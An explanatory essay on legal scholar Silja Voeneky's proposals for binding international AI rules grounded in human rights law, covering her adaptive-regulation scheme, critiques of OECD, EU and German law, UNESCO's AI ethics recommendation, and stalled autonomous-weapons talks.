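# Silja Voeneky's proposals for international AI governance and binding international law

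## What does Voeneky propose, and why does she think national and EU rules are not enough?

Silja Voeneky (also spelled Vöneky) is professor of public international law, comparative law and ethics of law at the University of Freiburg in Germany. She worked on other risky technologies before turning to artificial intelligence. According to her official University of Freiburg CV, she directed a Max Planck research group on the law and ethics of biotechnology from 2005, led the German Ethics Council's working group on biosecurity, and began her work on governing risk through international law at Harvard Law School in 2015–16. From 2018 she was a fellow of Freiburg's interdisciplinary research group on responsible AI.

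Voeneky has made two proposals. In 2020 she called for the United Nations or UNESCO to adopt a non-binding declaration on AI ethics and human rights, which would spell out how states' existing human rights obligations apply to AI. In 2022 she and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt proposed "adaptive regulation", in which an expert commission assesses each high-risk AI product and the company pays into a fund before the product goes on sale. A single state could adopt this scheme, but they also offer it as a model for a treaty.

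Voeneky's ideas came from earlier work listed in the University of Freiburg's *Publikationen Prof. Dr. Silja Vöneky*. A 2018 chapter dealt with human rights and the governance of risks that could kill very many people or end humanity, and she applied its reasoning to AI in the 2020 paper. She and Schmidt wrote both the 2022 chapter and a 2024 chapter on regulating non-military AI. Her latest statement is Voeneky (2025), in *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Its subtitle refers to the EU AI Act and to "the Need for Adaptive International AI Regulation", so she still considered international rules necessary after the EU adopted its own law.

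### The legal terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that legally binds those that join it. Customary international law is unwritten, and binds states because they follow certain rules and accept them as law. A state can stay out of a treaty, but it cannot escape a customary duty simply by declining to sign a document.

Soft law, in Voeneky's use, means rules that states or international organisations have agreed on without making them legally binding. Company codes do not count, since companies have no power to make international law in the first place. She reserves the word "regulation" for rule-making by states and international organisations, and uses "governance" for that plus the rules that private actors write for themselves. (Confusingly, the EU also calls one type of its laws a "regulation". The AI Act is one, and it applies directly in every member state.)

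Voeneky and Schmidt use "high-risk" to mean AI products and services that could cause major damage to individual rights, such as life and bodily integrity, or to common goods, such as the environment or a state's financial stability. The EU uses the same term for its own list, which in the 2021 draft of the AI Act included systems for biometric identification, recruitment, credit scoring and police lie detection. Voeneky and Schmidt ask whether self-driving cars, drones, brain–computer interfaces and financial trading systems belong in the category too.

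A global catastrophic risk is a future event that could kill a very large number of people or destroy a major part of the earth, and an existential risk is one that could cause human extinction. Voeneky and Schmidt consider superhuman AI a scenario with low probability and very high impact, and think states should take it into account when they write rules.

### The argument from cross-border effects

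Voeneky's case for global rules starts from the view that AI is a tool people develop, sell and use. As long as that remains true, people can decide on the rules for it. But AI research crosses borders, companies deploy the same system in many countries, and a system can affect people far from its developer. Voeneky concludes that the international community as a whole has to set the rules, alongside individual states and companies.

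This is a good argument for some coordination, but whether it supports universal rules depends on the harm. A state can deal with a biased recruitment tool largely by itself, because someone has to sell or use the tool on its territory. The EU does this through the AI Act, which applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

Other harms are harder to stop with national rules. Voeneky and Schmidt cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when one quickly completed order triggered automated selling that wiped nearly $1 trillion off US shares for several minutes. Foreign investors held some of those shares, but their governments had no say over the trading programs. The problem is greater with superhuman AI, because a ban in one country does little if a company in another builds the system. The argument for international rules is therefore strongest for the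 rarest and worst harms.

Voeneky and Schmidt accept national differences in ordinary cases. They suggest that a country with an ageing population and poor public transport might reasonably accept riskier self-driving cars than its neighbours would. They want international law to provide a common basis for assessing risk, which could also make up for national admission procedures that do not work.

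In 2020 Voeneky found binding, mostly European rules for single sectors such as data protection, medical devices and cars, but no general and universal regulation of AI. Two years later she and Schmidt reached the same conclusion, adding that states were not even negotiating a treaty because their interests diverged too much. International principles existed, but only as soft law. This account is partly out of date because the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has since adopted a Framework Convention on AI.

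### The comparison with biotechnology

Voeneky cites biotechnology as evidence that states can do better. It is a disruptive technology with large commercial interests behind it, yet states have adopted several binding treaties on it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty from 2000, regulates the movement of living genetically modified organisms across borders. It has more than 170 parties, not including the United States, and a supplementary protocol on liability took effect in 2018. Voeneky and Schmidt stress that the Cartagena Protocol rests on the precautionary principle, under which states act against a serious danger even while the science is uncertain.

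The Protocol still has some effect. In 2025 Germany's agriculture ministry commissioned a legal opinion from Voeneky and three co-authors on whether the EU's planned rules for plants made with new genomic techniques were compatible with the Protocol. This suggests that the ministry did not feel free to ignore the treaty.

The Protocol may be a limited guide to AI, though, because it deals with physical organisms that somebody has to ship. A developer can send a copy of an AI model over a network, or keep the model at home and serve foreign users through the internet. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, reports that sceptics of AI arms control expect AI to be exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology that comes out of civilian work. CNAS adds that states might still prohibit or regulate specific uses. The sceptics' objection is weaker against Voeneky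 and Schmidt's scheme than against a treaty on AI in general, because the scheme applies to particular products about to enter a market.

Voeneky's own reading of the biotechnology treaties raises a bigger difficulty. She notes that the Biological Weapons Convention gives too little protection against the misuse of research, because it does not limit or prohibit research for peaceful purposes. Superhuman AI could become dangerous during development, before anyone sells it, and the biotechnology treaties offer little precedent for dealing with that risk.

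The United States has not signed the treaty on modified organisms. The treaty can still work tolerably well, because importing states decide what they let in and American exporters have to comply. An AI treaty could use access to markets in the same way, but without the United States it could not regulate what American companies build and run at home, and the United States is one of the main countries where companies develop AI. The comparison shows that most of the world will accept binding and cautious rules on trade in a new technology, but not that the leading states will accept limits on developing one.

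### Does law have to lag behind technology?

Voeneky holds that political will decides whether meaningful rules exist, and she rejects the familiar explanation that global AI rules are lacking because technology moves too fast for lawmakers. Her best international example concerns cars.

A 1958 agreement under the UN's Economic Commission for Europe provides common technical rules for vehicles and lets states recognise one another's approvals. In 2017 and 2018 its members changed the rules on steering and braking to give semi-autonomous cars a legal basis. The new steering rules define automated functions by degree, from help with parking at up to 10 km/h to a function that judges when a lane change is possible and carries it out, over long periods, without a further command from the driver. Other laws, including the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and Germany's traffic act, refer to these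 UN rules, so one amendment affects several levels of law.

Voeneky thinks governments' political will depends on their interests. Nearly all governments want economic growth and national security, and they resist rules that seem to limit either. She sees this most clearly in the talks on autonomous weapons.

The car example supports her up to a point. International law can keep pace when a treaty and a forum for amending it already exist. Industry support also helps, and carmakers had good reason to want a legal basis for functions they hoped to sell. A rule that keeps a product off the market, or makes a company pay before selling it, lacks that support. Her argument also risks being circular if we judge whether states had the will to regulate by whether they did so. To be useful, it needs an explanation of what would change the interests involved, which the car example does not provide.

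Her later work is less confident about how quickly regulation can respond. In 2022 she and Schmidt conceded that legislation often takes a long time and that sensible rules may come too late. The University of Freiburg's *Containing the risks of new technologies without hampering innovation*, a press release on her joint research with a philosopher and a computer scientist, describes regulation as still lagging behind. These statements are compatible with the 2020 claim if it is read as denying only that the lag is inevitable. Adaptive regulation is meant to shorten the lag by having the legislature set the core rules once and experts adjust the details as evidence comes in.

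### Her criticism of German and EU law

Voeneky and Schmidt think that the two standard ways of controlling risky products both have serious gaps. Some states rely mainly on checks before a product reaches the market, but companies can get around these. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the diesel emissions scandal as examples. Other states, and the United States in many sectors, rely more on letting injured people sue afterwards. A company may then weigh a small and uncertain risk of a lawsuit against large profits now. If the damage is enormous, the company can settle cheaply or go bankrupt, and here they cite the American opioid crisis.

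Voeneky criticizes particular laws on similar grounds. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to permit highly and fully automated driving functions, provided the driver uses them for their "intended purpose". The act leaves the carmaker to define that purpose. Voeneky objects that the legislature has handed standard-setting to private companies in vague terms, and she and Schmidt argue that this may breach the constitutional requirement that legal rules be clear. Parliament also finished the law before the federal ethics commission on automated driving had published its report. Carmakers have less freedom than this suggests, since the act also refers to the UN vehicle rules. But her point about clarity still holds, because a driver has to consult the manufacturer's description to learn what the law allows.

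The EU's medical device rules cover devices that stimulate the brain, even ones sold to consumers with no medical purpose. For certain devices in the highest risk class, the rules add a consultation procedure before the product goes on sale, whereas a new drug has to pass clinical trials and obtain a permit. Voeneky sees no good reason for this difference if the danger to a person's health is the same, and it is hard to think of one. Lighter rules seem least justified for consumer devices, which have no medical benefit to offset the risk.

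Voeneky and Schmidt discussed the 2021 draft of the AI Act at greatest length. It required a "conformity assessment" for high-risk systems, carried out in some cases by the provider itself and in others with an outside body. They criticised the draft for lacking a permit procedure and relevant liability rules, and for letting authorities waive the assessment to protect key industrial assets. The Commission had defended its lighter approach by saying that the sector was young and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to build up, but Voeneky and Schmidt were not convinced.

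They argue that permits fail, but still criticize the draft for not requiring one because they think no single safeguard is enough. In their view, a law with neither a permit nor liability rules leaves too much uncovered. They did credit the draft with some flexibility, because the Commission could amend the list of high-risk uses. Voeneky later welcomed the EU's decision to go ahead, but told the University of Freiburg that regulation must be "proportionate and also adaptive" and that the draft did not yet take this sufficiently into account.

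### What the EU has changed since

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties are due to apply in stages. It still has no general permit procedure, and providers of most systems on its list of high-risk uses assess their own products. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate law, the EU's new Machinery Regulation, will require an outside assessment from January 2027 for machines in which AI performs a safety function. This addresses Voeneky's criticism for certain robots but for few other AI systems.

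The EU has made more progress on liability, though again outside the Act. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. The directive treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that the maker was at fault. It does not cover discrimination or turmoil on financial markets, and it cannot make a bankrupt company pay. The Commission also proposed a directive specifically on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

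Lawmakers added two things to the Act that bear on her concerns: a duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, which the 2021 draft had not specifically addressed. The draft needed this second, large addition before it became law, which is decent evidence for her view that rules on AI must be able to adapt. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* criticizes the Act's basic design, arguing that sorting systems by risk, rather than starting from rights as earlier EU law did, undermines its protection of human rights.

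Since 2025 the EU has been moving towards lighter rules. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, noted in September 2025 that the EU had begun to stress simplification. In November the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of revised digital laws that *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, from the Science Media Center, lists among its background material. The package included a proposal to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so the 2024 timetable can't be relied on to show which of them bind companies in late 2026. National enforcement has also been slow. According to the Science Media Center, Germany's plan to put its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in charge of the AI Act as central authority was still a ministry draft in autumn 2025.

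The retreat fits Voeneky's claim about political will. The EU passed a broad AI law when its governments wanted one, and the Commission moved to loosen it once worries about red tape grew. A treaty would be harder to loosen because its parties would have to agree on the change, but the same governments would first have to agree to the treaty.

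## Why does she base global AI rules on human rights?

Voeneky developed this argument before she applied it to AI. According to the University of Freiburg, she gave talks on existential risks and human rights at Harvard and Cambridge in 2016. She made the full case in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), which deals with dangers from scientific and technical progress. People create these risks, so people are responsible if the harm occurs. She observed that the debate on such risks had left out human rights law, and asked whether that law could support a worldwide system of rules. If it could, that would count against a claim she attributes to some scientists, that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants".

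### What makes a rule legitimate?

Voeneky and Neuman distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder*, the volume that contains the 2018 chapter. A rule is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it, and in the normative sense if it deserves acceptance. Voeneky uses the normative sense, so a rule on AI needs good reasons behind it, apart from the fact that a parliament or a conference of states adopted it. Her account of good reasons comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whose criteria include coherence, consistency and relevance. Putnam held that these criteria depend on our values, so Voeneky does not claim that her argument is value-neutral.

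She then connects legitimacy to existing international law, arguing that new international rules should be coherent with it insofar as it reflects justified moral values. With this qualification, she avoids claiming that whatever is law must be right. It also means that existing law can't settle the moral question by itself. For example, the number of states that have accepted a particular human right doesn't show that the right is justified.

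Voeneky thinks that several ethical theories can justify global AI rules. Deontological theories hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results, and she places human rights in this category. Utilitarians hold that we should choose the act most likely to maximise benefits, given the evidence we have. She considers both views reasonable and doubts that anyone can show that one is clearly better, so she looks for the theory best suited to regulating AI.

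Voeneky bases global AI rules on human rights largely because they are already law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty in force since 1976, has more than 170 parties, including the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights has its own court. Negotiators who start from these treaties don't have to agree on a moral theory first. The treaties also set out the interests at stake, such as life, privacy and non-discrimination on one side and freedom of research on the other. Voeneky derives freedom of research from the covenant's freedoms of thought and expression.

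Her point that courts can apply human rights holds much better in Europe than elsewhere. The covenant has no court. A UN committee of experts monitors it, but the committee's views on individual complaints do not legally bind states. When the United States ratified the covenant, it declared that its courts could not apply the main provisions directly. These rights are therefore hard to enforce before a judge in the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, even though they exist in international law.

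The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch, who contributed to the same volume, draws a different lesson from moral disagreement. He argues that if reasonable people disagree about basic justice, principled argument alone cannot make a norm legitimate, and an actual democratic process has to decide. Hinsch has constitutions and legislation in mind, and there is no comparable global process. But on his reasoning, the fact that states negotiated and ratified human rights treaties may support Voeneky's position more strongly than the fit between a deontological theory and AI.

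### Why not utilitarianism?

Voeneky rejects utilitarianism only as the primary standard, and would accept other ethical approaches where they are compatible with human rights. Her main objection is that many of the risks and benefits of AI cannot be quantified. For example, nobody can reliably quantify the risk that criminals will misuse a system, or the value of basic research, which may be necessary for benefits that nobody can yet foresee.

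This is a sound objection to any regulator who claims to have added everything up. It does less damage to utilitarianism as she defines it, because her definition refers to the available evidence and does not require precise figures. Her own theory faces the same difficulty, since a judge deciding whether a limit on freedom of research is proportionate needs the missing numbers as much as a utilitarian does. Freedom of research is not absolute, and a state may limit it in proportion to the danger, which depends on how probable and how severe the harm would be. Voeneky accepts this, and makes risk-benefit assessment part of interpreting human rights, as far as such an assessment is possible and rational.

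The two approaches still differ in what a state may sacrifice for a larger benefit. Suppose a diagnostic system saves lives overall but makes more mistakes than doctors do with patients from one ethnic minority. If only the number of lives saved matters, the system should be released. Under human rights law, those patients have their own claim, and the state must justify the unequal treatment or make the developer correct it, however large the total benefit.

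Rights usually concern harm, whereas rules on AI mostly concern the risk of harm. Voeneky connects them using the work of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who showed that a duty not to harm people can extend to a duty not to increase their risk of harm. Taken literally, the extended duty would forbid almost everything, since even driving to work increases somebody's risk. The proportionality test therefore also has to determine which risks people must accept.

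Her later work with Schmidt moves closer to utilitarian calculation. Their formula for a company's payment into the fund is meant to maximise total wealth, after counting the losses that bankrupt companies leave to the public. They also suggest that a society in special need of a product could lower the safety threshold for market entry if the fund guarantees compensation. This is hard to reconcile with a right to life, because compensation does not protect a person who has died. The scheme fits her human rights argument only if the duty to protect life sets a minimum level of safety that applies even when compensation is guaranteed.

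### What do human rights require of states?

Human rights treaties bind states but do not directly bind companies. A state must respect rights by not violating them itself, and it also has a duty to protect people from private actors. The duty to protect matters more for AI because companies develop most of the systems. It requires the state to take appropriate measures, usually laws, to protect life and health. Voeneky also counts privacy and non-discrimination among the core rights at risk. States have wide discretion in choosing these measures, but the measures must not be ineffective. A safety law that no authority enforces would presumably fail that standard.

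Voeneky also argues from human rights that people need a say in decisions about AI that affect them, but she concedes that lawyers still have to work out the procedures in more detail. A city that wants to buy a predictive policing system can hold a hearing, but it is much harder to picture how people would get a say over a model that a company offers in a hundred countries at once.

Voeneky adds two more specific standards. Where AI seriously threatens human rights or dignity, the law should keep a human in charge, so that a judge decides a person's fate and a soldier decides whether to use lethal force. An AI system should also perform at least as well as a human, or as well as a human expert if the task normally requires one. Voeneky disagrees with Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which went further and saw an ethical obligation to use AI wherever it does a task better than people. A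 system might one day meet her second standard by making fewer mistakes than judges do, but the first would still require a human judge. The case for keeping the judge would then have to rest on dignity and responsibility rather than accuracy.

### An example: research on brain data

Suppose a company wants to record brain signals from thousands of volunteers wearing consumer headsets and train an AI system to infer their mood and attention. The government wants to restrict the research. Brain data concerns Voeneky because she doubts that the EU's legal categories of health data and biometric data cover all of it. European courts would typically examine such a restriction in the following steps.

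The restriction needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim. The covenant lets states limit freedom of expression to protect the rights of others or public health, among other aims, and Voeneky reads the same provision as covering freedom of research. Protecting the volunteers' privacy and health is clearly a legitimate aim.

It must also be suitable, meaning that it must help achieve its aim. A ban on selling the recordings to advertisers would help protect privacy. Reserving the research for universities would help less, because universities lose data too.

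Then the restriction has to be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work equally well. A complete ban would probably fail this test, because the state could instead require informed consent and an ethics review, and limit how long the company stores the recordings and what else it does with them. If outsiders can easily identify people from their brain signals, the state has a case for a stricter rule, such as requiring the raw data to stay on the headset.

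Finally, the state weighs the loss to research, including possible medical benefits, against the probability and severity of the harm. A headset that only reads signals poses little physical danger, so privacy is the main concern. Health would matter much more for a device that also stimulates the brain, and the state could reasonably require clinical trials.

A state can also do too little. If it let companies collect and sell brain data without any safeguards, it would probably violate its duty to protect. German constitutional lawyers call the two limits the prohibition of excessive measures and the prohibition of insufficient measures. States have a lot of discretion between these limits. One country could require a licence for this research and another only consent, and both might comply with human rights law.

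Human rights exclude the extremes but leave open much of what a company would need to know before it starts work, which is a problem for an argument in favour of global rules. Voeneky therefore treats them as a starting point and wants the proposed declaration to make them more specific.

### Do these duties bind the United States and China?

The United States does not accept that the right to life in the covenant includes a duty to protect people from private actors, as it said in 2017 in comments on a draft interpretation by the UN Human Rights Committee. Voeneky acknowledges the objection and points to the covenant's text, which says that the right to life "shall be protected by law". She also cites the European Court of Human Rights, which has repeatedly found that states have a positive duty to protect life, though its judgments do not bind the United States.

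Her reading is more natural, because a law that didn't cover killings by private persons would hardly protect life. American law punishes murder and regulates dangerous products, but the dispute is over whether the United States owes this protection under international law, where other states could hold it to account. Her case for AI rules relies on this duty because it is the one that concerns companies.

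China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so most of the covenant's obligations do not bind China. China has joined the separate UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which contains the right to health, but the United States has signed that one without ratifying it. Neither covenant therefore fully binds both of the leading AI powers.

In 2022 Voeneky and Schmidt responded to this problem by relying on customary international law, which obliges every state to protect certain human rights. This approach works best for the right to life, which Voeneky counts as customary, and is less certain for privacy or freedom of research. Even for the right to life, the customary rule may not include the contested duty to control companies. A state that consistently objected while a customary rule was forming can also claim an exemption from it, and the United States could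 cite its 2017 comments to support such a claim.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a state must regulate what its companies do abroad. Voeneky thinks it must. The question matters a great deal for AI because a company can harm people in another country without having an office or selling a physical product there.

Gerald Neuman, Voeneky's co-editor, is more sceptical about how much human rights treaties can support. As Voeneky and Neuman summarise his chapter, even the nine core global treaties are too detailed and ambitious to serve as the standard of international legitimacy. That standard comes only from a small set of very basic norms, chiefly those that no state may depart from, such as the prohibitions of genocide and torture. Neuman was writing about when the international system treats a government as fully legitimate, not about AI. Voeneky can reply that privacy may be a good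 basis for AI rules without being a condition of a government's standing. But Neuman's argument does suggest that states agree less than the number of ratifications implies. A government that neglects privacy in its AI policy risks little of its standing with other governments.

Another contributor, the philosopher Mathias Risse, gives her a partial answer to the charge that human rights are a Western idea. He understands them as rights of membership in a world society, and argues that Confucians in particular could accept them on that basis. His argument might make ratification easier to defend in China, but only ratification itself would create a legal duty.

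### Does human rights law protect humanity?

Voeneky argues that human rights, which belong to individuals, are relevant to existential risks to humanity as a whole because humanity consists of individuals. In many countries a child born today can expect to live for more than 70 years, so she thinks states should consider their duties over a period of that length. She does not rely on rights for future generations. The one exception she notes to human rights law's focus on individuals is a provision in the 1990 Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which is soft law.

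The 70-year limit matters little for AI. She and Schmidt cite predictions of superhuman AI by 2050, well within the lifetime of today's children, and a disaster that killed everyone would violate the right to life of billions of people. But her approach leaves out the people who would never be born, a loss that many philosophers consider the worst part of extinction. If only living people count, a catastrophe that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 99 per cent. A utilitarian who includes future generations would see an enormous difference, and would want states to spend far more on preventing extinction.

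### Superhuman AI and the call for a pause

Voeneky prefers to classify AI systems by their possible effects on rights rather than by whether they are narrow or general, so her framework can cover both a superintelligent system and a biased recruitment tool. In 2020 she thought it uncertain whether superhuman AI would arrive within our lifetime. But she found it plausible that a system able to improve itself could do so faster and faster, until nobody could reliably predict what came next.

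The reasons she and Schmidt gave in 2022 do not really support their description of superhuman AI as a low-probability risk. They cite experts who expect superhuman AI by 2050 and warn that the dangers could arrive sooner than predicted, which fits an unknown probability better than a low one. The estimate also predates ChatGPT. Her argument does not depend on the low estimate, because a higher probability would justify stricter rules under the same test. It is less clear how far a state may restrict research today because of a harm whose probability nobody knows. Voeneky wants states to avoid disproportionate measures even then, but she sets no threshold.

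She and Schmidt suggested that the human oversight requirement in the draft AI Act could be read as prohibiting the aim of developing superhuman AI. This is a bold reading because the requirement concerns the design of high-risk systems, and the final Act largely exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium* (Spies, 2023) reports that the labs were to use that time to develop shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Voeneky joined the German debate within days. The University of Freiburg's *Press and Transfer* page lists a radio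 interview on 30 March and a statement for the Science Media Center on 3 April, but it gives only titles and dates, so it does not show whether she supported the pause.

Her framework could support a case for or against a pause. A voluntary pause restricts nobody's rights, but one imposed by a state would limit freedom of research and have to pass the proportionality test. Its short duration and narrow scope would count in its favour. It would be weakest on suitability, because labs in other countries could carry on, and the case for it would be much stronger if the main AI states acted together.

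The technology news site The Decoder reported that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. The same institute later organised a statement on superintelligence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell described as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a moratorium in the usual sense. Such a requirement is easier to justify under Voeneky's test because developers could continue once they had met it. But if nobody knew how to make a superintelligent system safe, the requirement would restrict research about as much as a ban.

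## Does she think soft law is enough, or is a treaty needed?

Human rights law leaves states wide discretion, so someone has to turn general rights into rules for AI. In 2020 Voeneky thought a non-binding text could do this, provided states built it on rights that already bind them. By 2022 she and Schmidt were describing a scheme that a treaty could establish, though they kept a soft-law declaration as an alternative.

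She sees several advantages in soft law. States can draft it quickly and with the help of experts, and it can record what governments already agree on. It may also acquire some normative force, meaning that states treat it as a standard to follow. Her complaint is about the content of the first international principles on AI.

### The OECD's principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019. Voeneky describes it as the first universal soft law on AI in general. When she wrote, 43 states had accepted it, including the United States, Japan and some countries outside the OECD. It contains five principles for "AI actors", such as companies that deploy or operate AI systems, and five recommendations for governments.

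The principles repeatedly use the word "should". AI actors should respect human rights, for example, and should adopt safeguards that are "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". A company could presumably meet that standard by showing that its safeguards are as good as its competitors'. Voeneky finds the transparency principle only slightly more substantive. It provides that people harmed by a decision should get enough plain information about the factors and logic behind it to challenge it.

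The Recommendation relies on "a systematic risk management approach" to address bias. Voeneky considers this too weak a standard of care for one of the central problems of AI. Under this approach, a company could find that its recruitment tool disadvantages women, record the problem, judge the risk acceptable and still sell the tool.

The accountability principle is similarly weak. It says AI actors "should be accountable" for the proper functioning of their systems, which Voeneky and Schmidt take to mean that they should report on what they are doing. The principle does not make them liable, so a person whom the recruitment tool wrongly rejects cannot claim compensation under it.

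Voeneky's most serious objection is that the Recommendation does not stress governments' duty to protect people's human rights from companies. It advises governments to invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem, create an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for change and co-operate internationally. She fears that such texts could weaken the duty to protect human rights by shifting attention from states to private actors, until human rights lose their relevance to AI rules.

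A recommendation can't cancel a treaty, so soft law could weaken human rights treaties only by changing how states apply them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty since they made it. If governments generally treated the OECD principles as all that human rights demand of them, the duty to protect could gradually come to be understood as requiring less. Voeneky gives no example of this happening. In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a handbook that Voeneky co-edited, Burri (2022) sees a related danger that "fuzzy ethics" will spread into domestic law and sideline international law.

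The OECD's work has also influenced binding international law. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD's updated definition from 2023.

The OECD revised the principles in May 2024. The new version lists harmful bias and threats to human rights among the risks that AI actors should manage, and calls for ways to override or shut down systems that threaten undue harm. It also refers to responsible business conduct, on which the OECD already has guidelines for multinational companies. People can complain about breaches of those guidelines to a national contact point, but its findings do not bind the company. The revision therefore addresses part of Voeneky's criticism on bias but very little of the rest, because the principles still use "should", create no liability and do not spell out states' duty to protect.

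### The declaration she proposed in 2020

Voeneky's alternative was a soft-law declaration on "AI Ethics and Human Rights", which states would negotiate at the UN or UNESCO. They would first identify the areas of AI research, development and use that pose severe risks to core human rights. The declaration would then set sector-specific rules for those areas, such as rules to protect brain data. It would also include familiar principles of AI ethics, such as fairness and explainability, as long as they fit with human rights and make those rights more specific.

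She relied on the rights in existing treaties and left open whether AI calls for new ones. She also noted an unresolved worry that if corporations could claim a new right, it might undermine the rights of people.

Voeneky's proposed declaration would also be non-binding, but unlike the text she criticises, it would interpret duties that states already have under human rights treaties and customary law. Suppose it said that a company needs a person's consent before inferring their mood from brain signals. A government that ignored this would not break the law merely by doing so. But if it had joined the UN covenant on civil and political rights, it would still have to protect people's privacy, and critics, national courts and the UN Human Rights Committee could cite the declaration as evidence of what that protection involves.

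This only works if the declaration interprets the rights generously. Governments that dislike strict rules would help to write it, and they could agree on a narrow reading of privacy that later made the covenant harder to use. Voeneky's fear about the OECD principles therefore also applies to her own remedy. A weak declaration might even do more harm than those principles, because it would be written as an interpretation of human rights law and they are not.

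Her model was UNESCO's 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights, which addresses mainly states and ties medical ethics to human rights. It sets out principles on matters such as informed consent and the work of ethics committees. The declaration is a good precedent for the form of her proposal but a poor one for the detail, because its principles are general and it has few rules for particular technologies.

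### How close did UNESCO come?

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) came less than two years after her proposal. The main text of Voeneky and Schmidt's 2022 chapter does not discuss the Recommendation, so her 2020 criteria are the best guide to how far it meets her demands.

UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics meets the central criterion. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states adopted the text, and its cornerstone is the protection of human rights and dignity. Much of it addresses governments directly, in policy areas including data, health, education and work. It also opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and says that people and organisations must bear liability, whatever part an AI system played in a decision.

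The wording is less of an improvement. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, all actors in an AI system's life cycle "should" respect, protect and promote human rights. The policy areas are also broader than the sector-specific rules that Voeneky wanted for severe risks. Brain data has been an exception only since November 2025, when UNESCO adopted a separate recommendation on neurotechnology.

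The Recommendation's main practical tool is an ethical impact assessment, which developers and governments can use to examine a system's effects. Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights and digital policy organisation, reviewed the draft and found the tool promising because it would draw on human rights law, but warned that it might distract from assessments based purely on human rights. This warning resembles Voeneky's worry about the OECD, since a company could complete an ethics exercise without asking whether anyone's rights were at stake.

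UNESCO went further than she had asked in one respect. Its constitution requires member states to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. Declarations like the one of 2005 do not carry these requirements. Governments therefore have a legal duty to consider and report on the AI Recommendation, though not to follow it.

Membership is a bigger problem. China took part in adopting the UNESCO Recommendation in 2021, but the United States was not a member then. The United States rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026. It also accepted the OECD's Recommendation, but China is not an OECD member.

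### Why the 2022 scheme points towards a treaty

Voeneky and Schmidt's 2022 proposal needs firmer law than the declaration did, because a declaration cannot compel a company to pay into the fund. They nevertheless offered it as a blueprint for either a treaty or a soft-law declaration that every state could implement, especially those where the main AI companies are based.

Both a declaration and a treaty would need national legislation. Under a declaration, a parliament could copy the scheme into its own law and repeal it at any time. A treaty would oblige the parties to legislate, and each would have grounds for a legal complaint if another did not hold its companies to the rules. This matters when governments fear that strict rules will drive companies abroad, and it is probably the best reason to prefer a treaty for this scheme.

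Voeneky and Schmidt did not claim that a treaty was within reach, and the clearest evidence against it came from weapons.

### Autonomous weapons

Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, states have debated weapons that select and attack targets without human control. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017. By 2019 it had agreed only on guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

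Voeneky described the disagreement among states behind this modest result. Austria and other states wanted a ban. Russia argued that autonomous weapons might make fewer errors than human operators, and the United States argued that they could reduce civilian casualties. France and Germany opposed a treaty and preferred a non-binding code of conduct.

There was disagreement even about what "human control" meant. Russia proposed that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene. Voeneky pointed out that the higher system might be another AI, in which case no human would make the final decision and there might be no one to convict of a war crime.

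In 2022 she and Schmidt found the arguments for banning autonomous weapons convincing but thought the states that develop, produce or sell them were unlikely to agree to a ban. They wanted their scheme to cover the weapons in the meantime. Some opponents of the weapons reject such rules because regulation could make the weapons look acceptable. Voeneky and Schmidt replied that regulation should at least close the responsibility gap. They feared that gaps in the law of war, criminal law and the rules on state responsibility might let a state avoid even paying compensation if its autonomous weapon unlawfully killed civilians.

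A fund could help with compensation, but it would not give prosecutors anyone to put on trial. The gap in responsibility seems widest in criminal law, where a conviction usually depends on what the accused knew or intended. A state, by contrast, is already responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. The scheme also depends on the experts seeing data on how a product performs in use, which a military that refuses a ban is unlikely to share.

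The talks have made little progress since. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more* (2026), the conference instead gave itself until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

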